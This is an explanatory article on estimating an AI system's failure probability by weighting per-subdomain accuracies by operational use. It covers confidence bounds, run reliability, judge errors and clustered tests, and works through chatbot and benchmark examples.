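# Estimating an AI system's failure probability from its accuracy on separate kinds of task, weighted by use

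## What does a reliability claim say that a benchmark score does not?

A computer system's reliability is the probability that it works without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers have estimated this probability for conventional software since the 1970s, and in the 2020s researchers extended their methods to image classifiers and large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots. A common way to estimate an AI system's reliability is to split its work into kinds of task, measure how often it fails at each kind, weight each failure rate by how often that kind comes up in real use, and add the results.

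AI developers usually publish a benchmark score rather than a reliability claim. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is typically the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Scores are a sound way to compare models or to check that a new version is no worse than the old one. But a score describes past performance on tasks chosen for the test, whereas a reliability claim is about future requests. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A benchmark score provides at most part of this.

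### The terms, in one example

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bills. The chatbot reads the company's policy documents and a summary of the customer's account, then answers or recommends that a human take over. It cannot change the account.

A *demand* is one complete request to the system, which either succeeds or fails. For the chatbot, Zhao treats a whole conversation about a billing dispute as one demand, which ends when the customer gets an answer, moves on to a human, gives up or reaches a limit on turns. The choice of unit can greatly change the failure rate. If 2% of single replies are wrong, errors are independent and one wrong reply makes the whole conversation fail, then about 18% of ten-reply conversations fail.

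A *failure* is a demand on which the system does not provide the required service. In Zhao's example, materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is over count as failures, but an awkward phrase does not. Somebody also has to decide whether handing the customer to a human is a success, and the measured failure rate depends on that decision.

The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure. It may be an expert reviewer, an automatic check or a second language model acting as judge. Oracles miss some failures and count some acceptable outputs as failures. Some of these mistakes are systematic. For instance, model judges tend to favour long answers.

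An assessor divides all demands into non-overlapping classes called *subdomains*. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the method to groups of language-model agents, defines them by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, so that demands within a class are about equally hard. The chatbot might have just two subdomains: questions about what a charge is for and disputes over refunds. The *subdomain failure rate* $q_k$ is the probability that the system fails on a random demand from subdomain $k$, which is one minus its accuracy there.

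The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands in real use. Over subdomains, it reduces to a list of *operational weights* that sum to one, where $p_k$ is the share of real demands that fall in subdomain $k$. The *test mix*, the share of test cases in each subdomain, may be quite different.

The *system failure probability* $Q$ is the probability that the system fails on the next demand drawn from the operational profile. The *run reliability* $R(n)$ is the probability that the system succeeds on all of the next $n$ demands. If demands are independent and $Q$ stays fixed, $R(n) = (1-Q)^n$.

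### One chatbot, two users

Suppose the chatbot fails on 1% of charge questions and 20% of refund disputes, and that a phone company and a travel agency both install the same version with the same settings. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Charge questions | Refund disputes | $Q$ | $R(20)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 95% | 5% | 2.0% | 67% |
| Travel agency | 30% | 70% | 14.3% | 5% |
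| Benchmark, half of each | 50% | 50% | 10.5% | 11% |

The benchmark accuracy is 89.5%, but neither company sees that accuracy in use. Both run the same software, yet the phone company has a decent chance of twenty good conversations in a row and the travel agency has almost none. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a handbook for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) pointed to the same effect in operating systems, whose users place very different demands on them and so see very different reliability.

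Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The phone company has staff available all night, so it is happy for the chatbot to hand over a hard case. The travel agency's office closes at six, so a customer handed over at midnight gets no help.

Conventional software does the same thing whenever it receives the same input in the same state, but we can still speak of its probability of failure because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make it fail, or when those inputs will turn up. This view prevailed over an objection from some experts. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) notes their argument that "reliability" is meaningless for programs because they fail systematically. Language models add a further source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random,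 so they can get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

A *fault* is a defect that causes failures, such as a bug in a program. Counting faults is a tempting substitute for measuring failures, but faults differ enormously in how often they do any harm. The classic evidence comes from E. N. Adams, who in 1984 studied nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults belonged to a class that each showed up, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. (Faults this rare came to light at all only because many customers ran the same products, so that the years of use piled up quickly.)

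Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these 5,000-year faults prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. A program with hundreds of known bugs can therefore be more reliable than one with three. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users tended to hit early.

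For Strigini and Littlewood, a fault's *size* is the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly drawn demand. Demands are drawn according to the operational profile, so size also depends on the user. If the chatbot misreads invoices in two currencies, that fault is large at the travel agency and very small at the phone company. Strigini and Littlewood also doubt that anyone can count faults properly, because one programmer may need five repairs to remove what another removes with one. Counting is presumably even harder for a language model, whose failures often can't be traced to a line of code.

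Lists of incidents have a similar problem. Forty complaints in a month would be alarming if there were 1,000 conversations, but unremarkable if there were a million. Pan and colleagues note that public records of AI failures rarely include how much the systems were used.

### Tests that look for faults and tests that estimate a rate

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, distinguished two functions of system testing: finding and removing defects, and establishing whether the finished software works well enough to pass on. The two call for different test cases. To find the chatbot's faults, a tester picks conversations where trouble seems likely, such as those in which customers change their story halfway or policies contradict each other. Estimating its failure rate requires sampling conversations at the frequencies of real use, and most of those will be routine.

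A test in which 120 of 500 deliberately hard cases fail may be very useful for finding faults, but the 24% failure rate does not estimate how often customers will see failures. Three failures in 500 ordinary conversations give the developer little information about what to fix, but they support an estimated failure rate of 0.6% for that pattern of use. Zhao places challenge benchmarks, whose tasks are curated and often difficult, closer to fault-finding. Benchmark results can still count as evidence of reliability if the tasks match the intended use, or if the assessor reweights the results to correct for the difference.

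Some testing experts have long objected that drawing cases at random is a poor way to find bugs. Strigini and Littlewood reply that testing shouldn't be judged by the number of bugs it finds, because random draws from real use tend to expose faults in proportion to how often they cause failures, and so find the ones that matter most. They cite John Musa's report on an AT&T telephone system in which 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. Customer-reported problems fell to a tenth of their level in the previous major release. AT&T had also introduced other quality techniques on the project, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the testing.

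### What a run of successes supports

Suppose an assessor draws $N$ demands from a single class, with an unknown failure rate $q$, and the system succeeds on all of them. It would be wrong to conclude that $q$ is zero. If each demand fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, then the chance of $N$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^N$, and a high failure rate makes such a run unlikely. The assessor picks a small probability $\alpha$, say 1%, and solves

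$$(1-q)^N = \alpha$$

for $q$. Any failure rate above the solution would have produced a clean run less than 1% of the time. The solution is a 99% *confidence bound*, an upper limit from a procedure that gives a true limit at least 99% of the time.

Turned round, the equation gives the number of clean tests that a claim requires, $N = \ln\alpha / \ln(1-q)$. For a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence this comes to 4,603. Bishop and colleagues give 4,602, which matches a Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely before the tests. For small rates, $N$ is roughly $4.6/q$ at 99% confidence and $3/q$ at 95%, so a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many tests. (Tests spread over several subdomains, in a mix unlike real use, need a different formula.)

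Zhao's illustrative rule for the billing chatbot is to accept it only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. By the formula, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, or 188 with one. Zhao imagines a test campaign that ends with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Because the bound is above 2.5%, the evidence does not support acceptance, even though the estimate is below that limit. The evidence also does not prove that the true failure rate is above 2.5%. More tests might settle the question either way.

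All this assumes that the oracle is always right, that the tests arise with the same probabilities as in real use, that their outcomes are independent and that the system does not change. Bishop and colleagues stress that doubt about such assumptions should lower the assessor's confidence, by an amount that is hard to calculate. Their real-world example is the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was a failure probability no worse than one in ten thousand demands, but in the early 1990s the experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one in a thousand would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Representative testing after the reactor was licensed supported that weaker figure with high confidence.

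Some reliability targets are too strict to verify with this kind of testing. Certain aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours, and showing that with 99% confidence would take about 525,000 years of operation without a failure.

### Safety and security

Reliability measures how often a system fails, while safety depends on how much harm the failures do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, point out that a system is reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and safe but unreliable if it fails often and harmlessly. An assessor can apply the same statistics to dangerous failures alone, but must separately determine which failures are dangerous. Security is less closely related to reliability than safety is, because an attacker picks the inputs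 most likely to break the system. A failure probability averaged over ordinary customers is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker will achieve.

### From Musa's profiles to Zhao's argument

Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, dates the operational profile to a 1987 book he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto. They wanted tests, and the reliability figures drawn from them, to be as realistic as possible. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a systematic way to determine a profile and used it to direct both development and testing, so that the most-used functions got the most attention. Lyu (1996), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook, repeats the standard American definition of software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation "for a specified period of time in a specified environment", where the environment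 includes the user.

In 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted the definition to language models by replacing the period of time with a number of future tasks, each in a fresh session. Reliability is then the $R(n)$ defined above.

In a 2026 article, Zhao concludes that reliability belongs to a model together with its users. The argument rests partly on the example of the phone company and the travel agency, but Zhao thinks that a separate profile for each user is not enough. Users also differ in what they require and in how they word the same request, which can change whether a language model gets it right. A reliability claim should therefore name the users, the unit of use, the failures that count, the exact version of the service and the strength of the evidence, and it would lapse if any of these changed materially. Zhao presents this as a research programme. Nobody has yet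 tested the whole scheme against a real deployment, and it covers language-model services, not agents that take actions on their own.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" differently. They score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with metrics meant to be independent of accuracy, and found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This finding doesn't apply to $Q$, because $Q$ falls when accuracy rises in the subdomains that people use. But their criticism of averages does apply to $Q$. If a chatbot with a $Q$ of 2% fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on nothing else, the company can send those customers to a human, which it can't do for a chatbot with the same $Q$ that fails at random.

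## How are subdomain accuracies combined into one figure?

To get the system failure probability $Q$, an assessor multiplies each subdomain failure rate by its operational weight and adds the results:

$$Q = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Suppose the phone company's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations, of which about 9,500 are charge questions and 500 are refund disputes. If 1% of the charge questions and 20% of the refund disputes fail, there are 95 + 100 = 195 failures. That is 1.95% of all conversations, which equals the weighted sum 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20.

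In general, the formula follows from the law of total probability, which splits the probability of an event over a set of non-overlapping cases. Let $F$ be the event that the next demand fails and $K$ the subdomain it comes from. Every demand belongs to exactly one subdomain, so

$$P(F) = \sum_k P(K=k)\,P(F \mid K=k)$$

where $P(K=k)$ is $p_k$ and $P(F \mid K=k)$ is $q_k$. This step doesn't assume that failures are independent or that the subdomains have anything in common. It does need the subdomains to cover everything. If 5% of conversations fit none of them, the weights add up to only 0.95, and the sum treats the missing 5% as though they never failed. The assessor therefore needs a class for everything else, with tests of its own.

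Since the weights sum to one, the same calculation works with accuracies: $1-Q = \sum_k p_k(1-q_k)$.

### Adding a middle level

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group related subdomains into *domains*, such as coding and reasoning. Let $W_d$ be the share of all demands that fall in domain $d$, and $w_{k|d}$ the share of that domain's demands that fall in subdomain $k$. The assessor works out a failure probability for each domain, $Q_d = \sum_k w_{k|d}\,q_k$, and then combines the domains:

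$$Q = \sum_d W_d Q_d = \sum_d \sum_{k \in d} (W_d\, w_{k|d})\, q_k = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

The last step holds because $W_d\,w_{k|d}$ equals $p_k$. If 15% of demands are coding and 20% of coding demands are basic Python, then 3% of all demands are basic Python. The two-level calculation therefore gives the same number as the flat one, as would a calculation with more levels.

The middle level is still useful because a programmer may want a figure for coding, while a vendor may want one for the whole system and a Python developer one for Python alone. It also matters in HIP-LLM, the statistical model that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built, because test results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain.

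### Why the accuracies are not multiplied

It may seem that a system with four subdomains has four chances to go wrong, so that its accuracies should be multiplied. But each demand falls in only one subdomain, and the system's accuracy in the other three has no bearing on it. The product gives the probability of succeeding on four demands, one from each subdomain, which is a different quantity. It also shrinks whenever the assessor splits a subdomain in two, although the system and its users stay the same. (Multiplication is right when a single demand has to pass through several components that fail independently and all have to work.)

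A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest subdomain failure rates, which makes for a quick check on the arithmetic.

The usual benchmark average is also a weighted average, with the same weight for every benchmark. It equals $1-Q$ for users who spread their demands evenly over the benchmarks, and for other users only by coincidence. Another common figure is the share of all test tasks that the model got right. It weights each benchmark by its share of the test tasks, which is the test mix. Neither figure uses information about real demands.

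### A worked example

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding datasets and two reasoning datasets. MBPP has basic Python tasks, and DS-1000 has data-science problems that use libraries such as pandas. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H is multiple-choice reading comprehension at high-school level. Each model got one attempt per task, with no memory of earlier tasks. The models are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores only illustrate the arithmetic.

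The weights are 0.204 for MBPP and 0.796 for DS-1000 within coding, 0.483 for BoolQ and 0.517 for RACE-H within reasoning, and 0.149 for coding and 0.851 for reasoning across the two. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success probabilities are

- coding: 0.204 × 0.471 + 0.796 × 0.420 = 0.4304
- reasoning: 0.483 × 0.909 + 0.517 × 0.552 = 0.7244
- system: 0.149 × 0.4304 + 0.851 × 0.7244 = 0.681

The same steps give 0.812 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flat form gives the same totals, and it also shows where the failures come from:

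| | Weight $p_k$ | GPT-4o accuracy | Added to $Q$ | Sonnet 4.5 accuracy | Added to $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0% | 47.1% | 1.6 points | 45.0% | 1.7 points |
| DS-1000 | 11.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 points | 49.3% | 6.0 points |
| BoolQ | 41.1% | 90.9% | 3.7 points | 90.0% | 4.1 points |
| RACE-H | 44.0% | 55.2% | 19.7 points | 84.0% | 7.0 points |
| System | 100% | 68.1% | 31.9 points | 81.2% | 18.8 points |

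GPT-4o has its lowest accuracy on DS-1000, but RACE-H adds almost three times as much to its $Q$ because it has nearly four times the weight. A developer who wants fewer failures in use should consider how often a weakness comes up as well as how bad it is, as with Adams's software faults.

Almost all of the gap between the two models also comes from RACE-H. GPT-4o has the highest accuracy of the four models on MBPP and BoolQ but ranks last overall. The other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, have combined figures of 0.798 and 0.812.

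The unweighted averages are much lower, at 59% for GPT-4o and 67% for Sonnet 4.5. All the models do worse at coding, which counts for half of the unweighted average and only 15% of the weighted one. The weighted figures don't describe any real users either, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage records. They set the weights in proportion to dataset size and call the result a simulated profile, meant to show how the method works.

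### A discrepancy in the published results

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that all four models have a probability of about 0.80 to 0.87 of succeeding on the next task, with GPT-4o close behind Sonnet 4.5. But applying their weights to the accuracies in their table gives 0.68 for GPT-4o, the lowest of the four, and no more than 0.82 for any model. Their estimates also depend on prior beliefs, but with thousands of test tasks, these could hardly raise GPT-4o's figure by twelve points.

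GPT-4o would need an accuracy of about 0.82 on RACE-H, instead of 0.55, to reach even 0.80. Yet the paper uses the 0.55 elsewhere to show that GPT-4o's result depends heavily on the weights. There are also smaller mismatches. Haiku 3.5 is lowest on RACE-H in the text but highest in the table. A caption gives Sonnet 4.5 an accuracy of 0.471 on MBPP, but in the table that figure is GPT-4o's.

A mix-up between models might explain some of this, but settling which numbers are right would require the raw counts. The discrepancy remains in the manuscript by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* accepted in 2026. It doesn't affect the formula, but it makes that text an unreliable basis for ranking the four models.

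### Runs of demands

The run reliability $R(n)$ depends on how demands are spread among users, as well as on $Q$.

If each demand is drawn independently from the whole mix, it succeeds with probability $1-Q$ whatever came before it, and the earlier formula $R(n) = (1-Q)^n$ holds. This independence might be roughly true of a service that takes requests from thousands of people in no particular order. Small differences in $Q$ lead to large relative differences in $R(n)$ as $n$ grows. With the success probabilities calculated above, Sonnet 4.5 has about a 12% chance of ten successes in a row and GPT-4o about 2%.

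Now suppose that each user stays in one subdomain. One person only asks yes/no questions about short passages, and another only does reading exercises. A user in subdomain $k$ gets $n$ successes with probability $(1-q_k)^n$. If $p_k$ is the share of users in each subdomain and all of them make $n$ demands, a randomly chosen user has a clean run with probability

$$R(n) = \sum_k p_k (1-q_k)^n$$

Take two equally weighted subdomains with GPT-4o's accuracies on BoolQ and RACE-H, 0.909 and 0.552:

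| Demands $n$ | Every demand from the whole mix | Each user in one subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | 4% | 19% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 7% |

Both columns have the same expected number of failures, 2.7 in every ten demands. But when each user stays in one subdomain, the failures are concentrated among users of the weak subdomain, so more of the other users have none. At ten demands, the 19% chance of no failures is an average of 39% for users of the strong subdomain and 0.3% for users of the weak one.

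Most real users are in between, with one main kind of task and occasional others. For a given overall mix, their average run reliability lies between the values in the two columns if they all make the same number of demands and each user's demands are independent draws from that user's own mix.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the whole-mix formula for the whole system. They suggest that their curves could help a team that reviews legal documents choose a model for a long sequence of similar tasks. Such a team probably stays in one subdomain, so it should use a curve for its own kind of task, which their method can also produce, instead of the system-wide curve.

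### Why uncertainty raises the expected run reliability

So far $Q$ has been a known number, but in practice an assessor has only an estimate. Strigini and Wright (2014) showed in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* that putting the average estimate into $(1-Q)^n$ gives a run reliability that is either too low or exactly right.

Suppose an assessor thinks that $Q$ is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability. The mean is 10%, which gives a chance of twenty successes of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. But the chance is 82% if $Q$ is 1% and 1.5% if $Q$ is 19%. These average 42%, more than three times the figure from the mean.

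The reason is that $(1-q)^n$ is a convex function of $q$ for $n$ above one, which means that its graph bends upwards. A straight line between two points on such a graph lies above the graph, so the average of the two heights is greater than the height at the average. In symbols,

$$E[(1-Q)^n] \ge (1-E[Q])^n$$

where $E$ stands for the average over the assessor's beliefs. For $n = 1$ the two sides are equal. This is the same algebra as for users who stay in one subdomain. There, the different failure rates all exist at once among different users, whereas here only one value of $Q$ is true and the assessor doesn't know which.

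The mean also sets an upper limit of $1-E[Q]$ on the expected run reliability, because $(1-q)^n$ is never greater than $1-q$. The expected run reliability reaches this limit only if the assessor believes that the system either always works or always fails. With a mean failure probability of 10% and twenty demands, it can be anywhere from 12% to 90%, depending on how the assessor's beliefs are spread.

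How much this matters depends on the amount of testing. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the beliefs is small, the expected run reliability exceeds the figure from the mean by a proportion of roughly

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-E[Q])^2}$$

For Sonnet 4.5, a standard deviation of half a percentage point would raise the chance of ten successes by less than 0.2% of its value. The effect is large for a system that has had few tests or may have an undiscovered design error. Strigini and Wright mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight despite rigorous assessment. They argue that anyone assessing a complex system should always allow some chance that its failure probability is very high. Assuming the worst would not solve the problem, because it would mean rejecting many systems that are probably fine.

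Using the mean is therefore a cautious simplification, which suits most safety decisions. Oddly, though, of two systems with the same mean failure probability, the less predictable one has the better chance of a lifetime without failure, so a regulator may have to choose between low risk and predictability. Overconfident experts may also do less harm than underconfident ones, because a belief that is too narrow lowers the estimated run reliability.

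This reasoning assumes that the mean is correct. If the mean is too optimistic, the calculation may be too. Strigini and Wright also note that the bound can fail for a system made of several components that fail independently. Uncertainty about the failure probability does not make the system itself more reliable. In the example, the chatbot's chance of twenty successes is either 82% or 1.5%, and more tests would help to show which.

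### Groups that the average hides

$Q$ can be low even when a small group gets terrible service. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $p_k q_k$ can't exceed $Q$, and the failure rate in subdomain $k$ can be as high as $Q/p_k$. If $Q$ is 2%, a subdomain with 10% of the demands may fail 20% of the time, and one with 2% of the demands may fail every time.

Suppose 2% of the phone company's customers write in Welsh, and the chatbot fails in half of their conversations and in 1% of everyone else's. Then $Q$ = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.0%, the same as for a chatbot that fails in 2% of conversations with each group. The obvious remedy is to publish each $q_k$ next to $Q$ and to set a limit for each subdomain as well as for the total.

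That only helps if the group has a subdomain of its own. Welsh speakers ask about charges and about refunds, so a table with one row for each kind of request would still hide them. The assessor can calculate a separate figure for the group,

$$Q_g = \sum_k p_{k|g}\, q_{k|g}$$

where $p_{k|g}$ is the group's own mix of requests and $q_{k|g}$ the failure rate on its requests. $Q_g$ may be high because the group makes harder requests, or because the system does worse on the same requests when they come from that group. Reweighting existing results by the group's mix will reveal the harder requests. Finding out whether the system does worse on the same requests takes tests on the group's own conversations.

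A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten in Welsh, and even if all ten succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the Welsh failure rate would be 26%. The company can run more Welsh tests than real use would produce, because the weights restore the true proportions when it calculates $Q$. But tests cost money, so it can't do this for every conceivable group, and somebody has to decide which ones matter most.

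### Failures of different severity

$Q$ also gives a wrong opening time and a leaked bank statement equal weight. One remedy is to sort failures into severity classes, putting each failed demand in the worst class that applies. If $q_{k,s}$ is the probability that a demand from subdomain $k$ ends in a failure of class $s$, then $Q_s = \sum_k p_k q_{k,s}$ is the system's probability of such a failure, and the $Q_s$ add up to $Q$.

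Another way is to give each class a cost $c_s$ and calculate the expected cost of a demand:

$$L = \sum_k p_k \sum_s c_s\, q_{k,s}$$

Suppose the phone company is choosing between two versions of its chatbot, and assigns a harm of 1 to an ordinary mistake and 100 to a disclosure of private details. The old version makes ordinary mistakes in 1.99% of conversations and discloses private details in 0.01%. The new version makes ordinary mistakes in 1.4% and discloses private details in 0.1%. The new version has a lower $Q$ than the old one (1.5% against 2.0%) but a higher expected harm per hundred conversations (11.4 against 3.0).

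The answer depends heavily on the costs, which are a matter of judgement. If a disclosure had a cost of 5 instead of 100, the new version would have the lower expected cost. An expected cost also allows many small improvements to make up for a serious failure. If the company finds that unacceptable, it should put a separate limit on the probability of disclosures. To show with 95% confidence that disclosures happen in fewer than 0.01% of conversations, it would need to test about 30,000 conversations and find none.

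Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that their definition could also use scores between 0 and 1 instead of success and failure. The weighted sum then gives the average score in use. However, the formula $(1-Q)^n$ no longer gives the chance of completing $n$ tasks without a failure, because systems with the same average score can have different chances of doing so. For example, a system that scores 0.9 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on nine tasks out of ten and 0 on the other, but only the second fails a task completely.

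## What must be true for the weighted sum to be right?

The weighted sum is exact when it uses the true failure rates $q_k$, but an assessor has only test results. Using these instead assumes that the subdomains cover all use without overlapping, the test cases resemble real demands, the oracle is accurate, test outcomes are independent, the system stays the same, and every demand starts from the same state.

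Most of these assumptions are familiar from safety engineering. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and computer-based systems, sets five conditions for the statistical testing of safety systems that rarely have to act. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list them, and they match the six assumptions as follows:

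| Assumption | Condition in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|
| Subdomains cover all use without overlap | Tests have the same distribution as real demands |
| Test cases resemble real demands | The same condition |
| Accurate oracle | An adequate mechanism detects any failure |
| Independent test outcomes | Test runs are independent with respect to the cause of failure |
| Fixed system | No separate condition |
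| Reset between demands | Part of independence |

The other two conditions in the standard are more than 100 tests and no failures. They concern the confidence bound for a run with no failures, and the weighted sum doesn't need them. Unlike the standard, the weighted sum also allows the test mix to differ from the operational weights, as long as the tests within each subdomain are representative.

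A system that shuts down a nuclear reactor meets most of these conditions easily, for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot. Every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so the oracle only has to check whether one occurred. The system resets after each shutdown, and if a test fails, engineers correct the software and start the whole series again.

### Subdomains that cover all use without overlap

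If a share $u$ of real demands falls outside every tested subdomain, $Q$ can be between the sum over the tested subdomains and that sum plus $u$. Suppose the phone company launches a roaming plan, and 5% of conversations are about roaming, which nobody has tested. If the other 95% go on as before, $Q$ is between 1.85% and 6.85%. Zhao points out that weighting cannot replace tests on the missing kind of demand.

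Overlap usually has a smaller effect. Suppose 93% of customers only ask about a charge, 3% only dispute a refund and 4% do both. An assessor who counts the last group in both subdomains gets weights of 97% and 7%, and a sum of 2.37%. If the two parts of a mixed conversation fail independently, the true failure probability is 2.36%. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a conversation twice if both parts fail.

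Bishop and Povyakalo apply the same reasoning to segments of program code, several of which may run during one demand. Instead of weights, they use the average number of times each segment runs per demand. These averages need not sum to one, and the result is a cautious estimate.

Rescaling overlapping weights to sum to one is a mistake. Here it would give 2.28%, which is too low. The unscaled sum could also be too low if two problems in one conversation are harder for a chatbot than either alone, which seems likely. The safest fix is a separate subdomain for mixed conversations, with its own tests.

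### Test cases that resemble real demands

Let $t_k$ be the tested rate, meaning the failure rate that the system would show in subdomain $k$ after an unlimited number of tests from the assessor's source. If the weights are exactly right, the remaining error is

$$Q - \sum_k p_k t_k = \sum_k p_k q_k - \sum_k p_k t_k = \sum_k p_k (q_k - t_k)$$

Better information about the weights can't remove this error, because the $p_k$ are already correct. (Wrong weights would add a separate error.) More tests from the same source don't help either, since they only bring the estimate closer to $t_k$.

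For example, suppose the refund tests come from the tidy cases in a staff training manual, and the chatbot fails on 10% of them but on 20% of real disputes. The travel agency's estimate is then 7.3%, when the correct figure is 14.3%. The phone company's estimate is too low by only half a percentage point, because it has few refund disputes.

The direction of the error depends on where the tests come from. A benchmark of deliberately hard tasks overstates the failure probability, while tidy examples, or tasks the model saw in training, understate it. Errors in different subdomains may cancel, but an assessor can't assume they will.

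Measured accuracy can be misleading if the test questions are worded differently from users' requests, even when they ask for the same things. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This is an extreme result for an old model, but it shows why one standard wording per question may not be enough. Zhao proposes estimating how often users put the same request in each form, and testing across those forms. If the tests are already a random sample of real conversations, the results include this variation, and adding it separately would count it twice.

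The best solution is to test the system on a random sample of real demands from each subdomain. If privacy rules or a lack of customers make that impossible, narrower subdomains can help, because when the system is equally likely to fail on every demand in a subdomain, it doesn't matter which ones the assessor tests. Statistical models can represent some of the variation that remains.

### An accurate oracle

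Suppose the oracle is a language model that wrongly flags a share $a$ of good conversations (its false-alarm rate) and overlooks a share $b$ of failures (its miss rate). If the true failure rate is $q$, the share of conversations that it flags is

$$r = (1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q)$$

With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, the results for the chatbot are:

| | True failure rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
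| Charge questions | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Refund disputes | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Phone company, $Q$ | 1.95% | 3.7% |
| Travel agency, $Q$ | 14.3% | 14.6% |

The judge's estimate of the failure rate on charge questions is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the conversations it flags there are false alarms. Its estimate for refund disputes is almost right. False alarms and misses balance when the true rate is $a/(a+b)$, here 16.7%. The estimate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. False alarms therefore distort the estimate more when the system is more reliable.

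False alarms also make it hard to pass a test that allows no failures. Under Zhao's acceptance rule, 119 conversations without a failure were enough to pass. With this judge, even a perfect chatbot would have only a 9% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a false alarm.

If the assessor knows both error rates, solving the equation for $q$ corrects the estimate:

$$q = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

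But when failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the corrected failure rate a lot. For charge questions, the corrected failure rate would be 1.6% if the false-alarm rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, and 0.4% if it were 2.5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 conversations that an expert has checked and found good.

Having an expert review every flagged conversation, about 29 in every thousand charge questions, is cheaper and removes the false alarms. The misses are harder to find because only about one of the other 971 conversations is a failure. But if the miss rate is 10%, overlooking them lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

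The judge's error rates may also differ between subdomains, so a correction for one may be wrong for another. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Two judges may share the same bias and agree on a wrong verdict, so the assessor also needs some cases for which the right verdict is known.

### Independent test outcomes

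Outcomes are independent if, once the failure rate is known, one test's result does not help predict another's. Tests that share a cause of failure break this assumption. If a billing error affects twenty customers and the chatbot misunderstands it, all twenty may get wrong answers. Answers to questions about the same passage, or answers based on the same out-of-date policy document, can also fail together.

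This kind of dependence doesn't push the weighted sum in either direction, as long as the sample represents real use. But it makes the estimate less certain than the number of tests suggests. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision. For $N$ tests in equal clusters of $m$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

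where $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose 2,000 conversations come from 100 billing errors, with twenty conversations about each, and $\rho$ is 0.2. Then $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 417, and the margin of error is 2.2 times as wide as the usual formula gives. One conversation about each of 417 billing errors would have been just as informative, at about a fifth of the cost.

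The assessor can therefore test more clusters with fewer cases in each, or calculate the margin of error from the clusters instead of the individual tests. Miller recommended the second approach for language-model benchmarks in a 2024 report for Anthropic, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues discuss.

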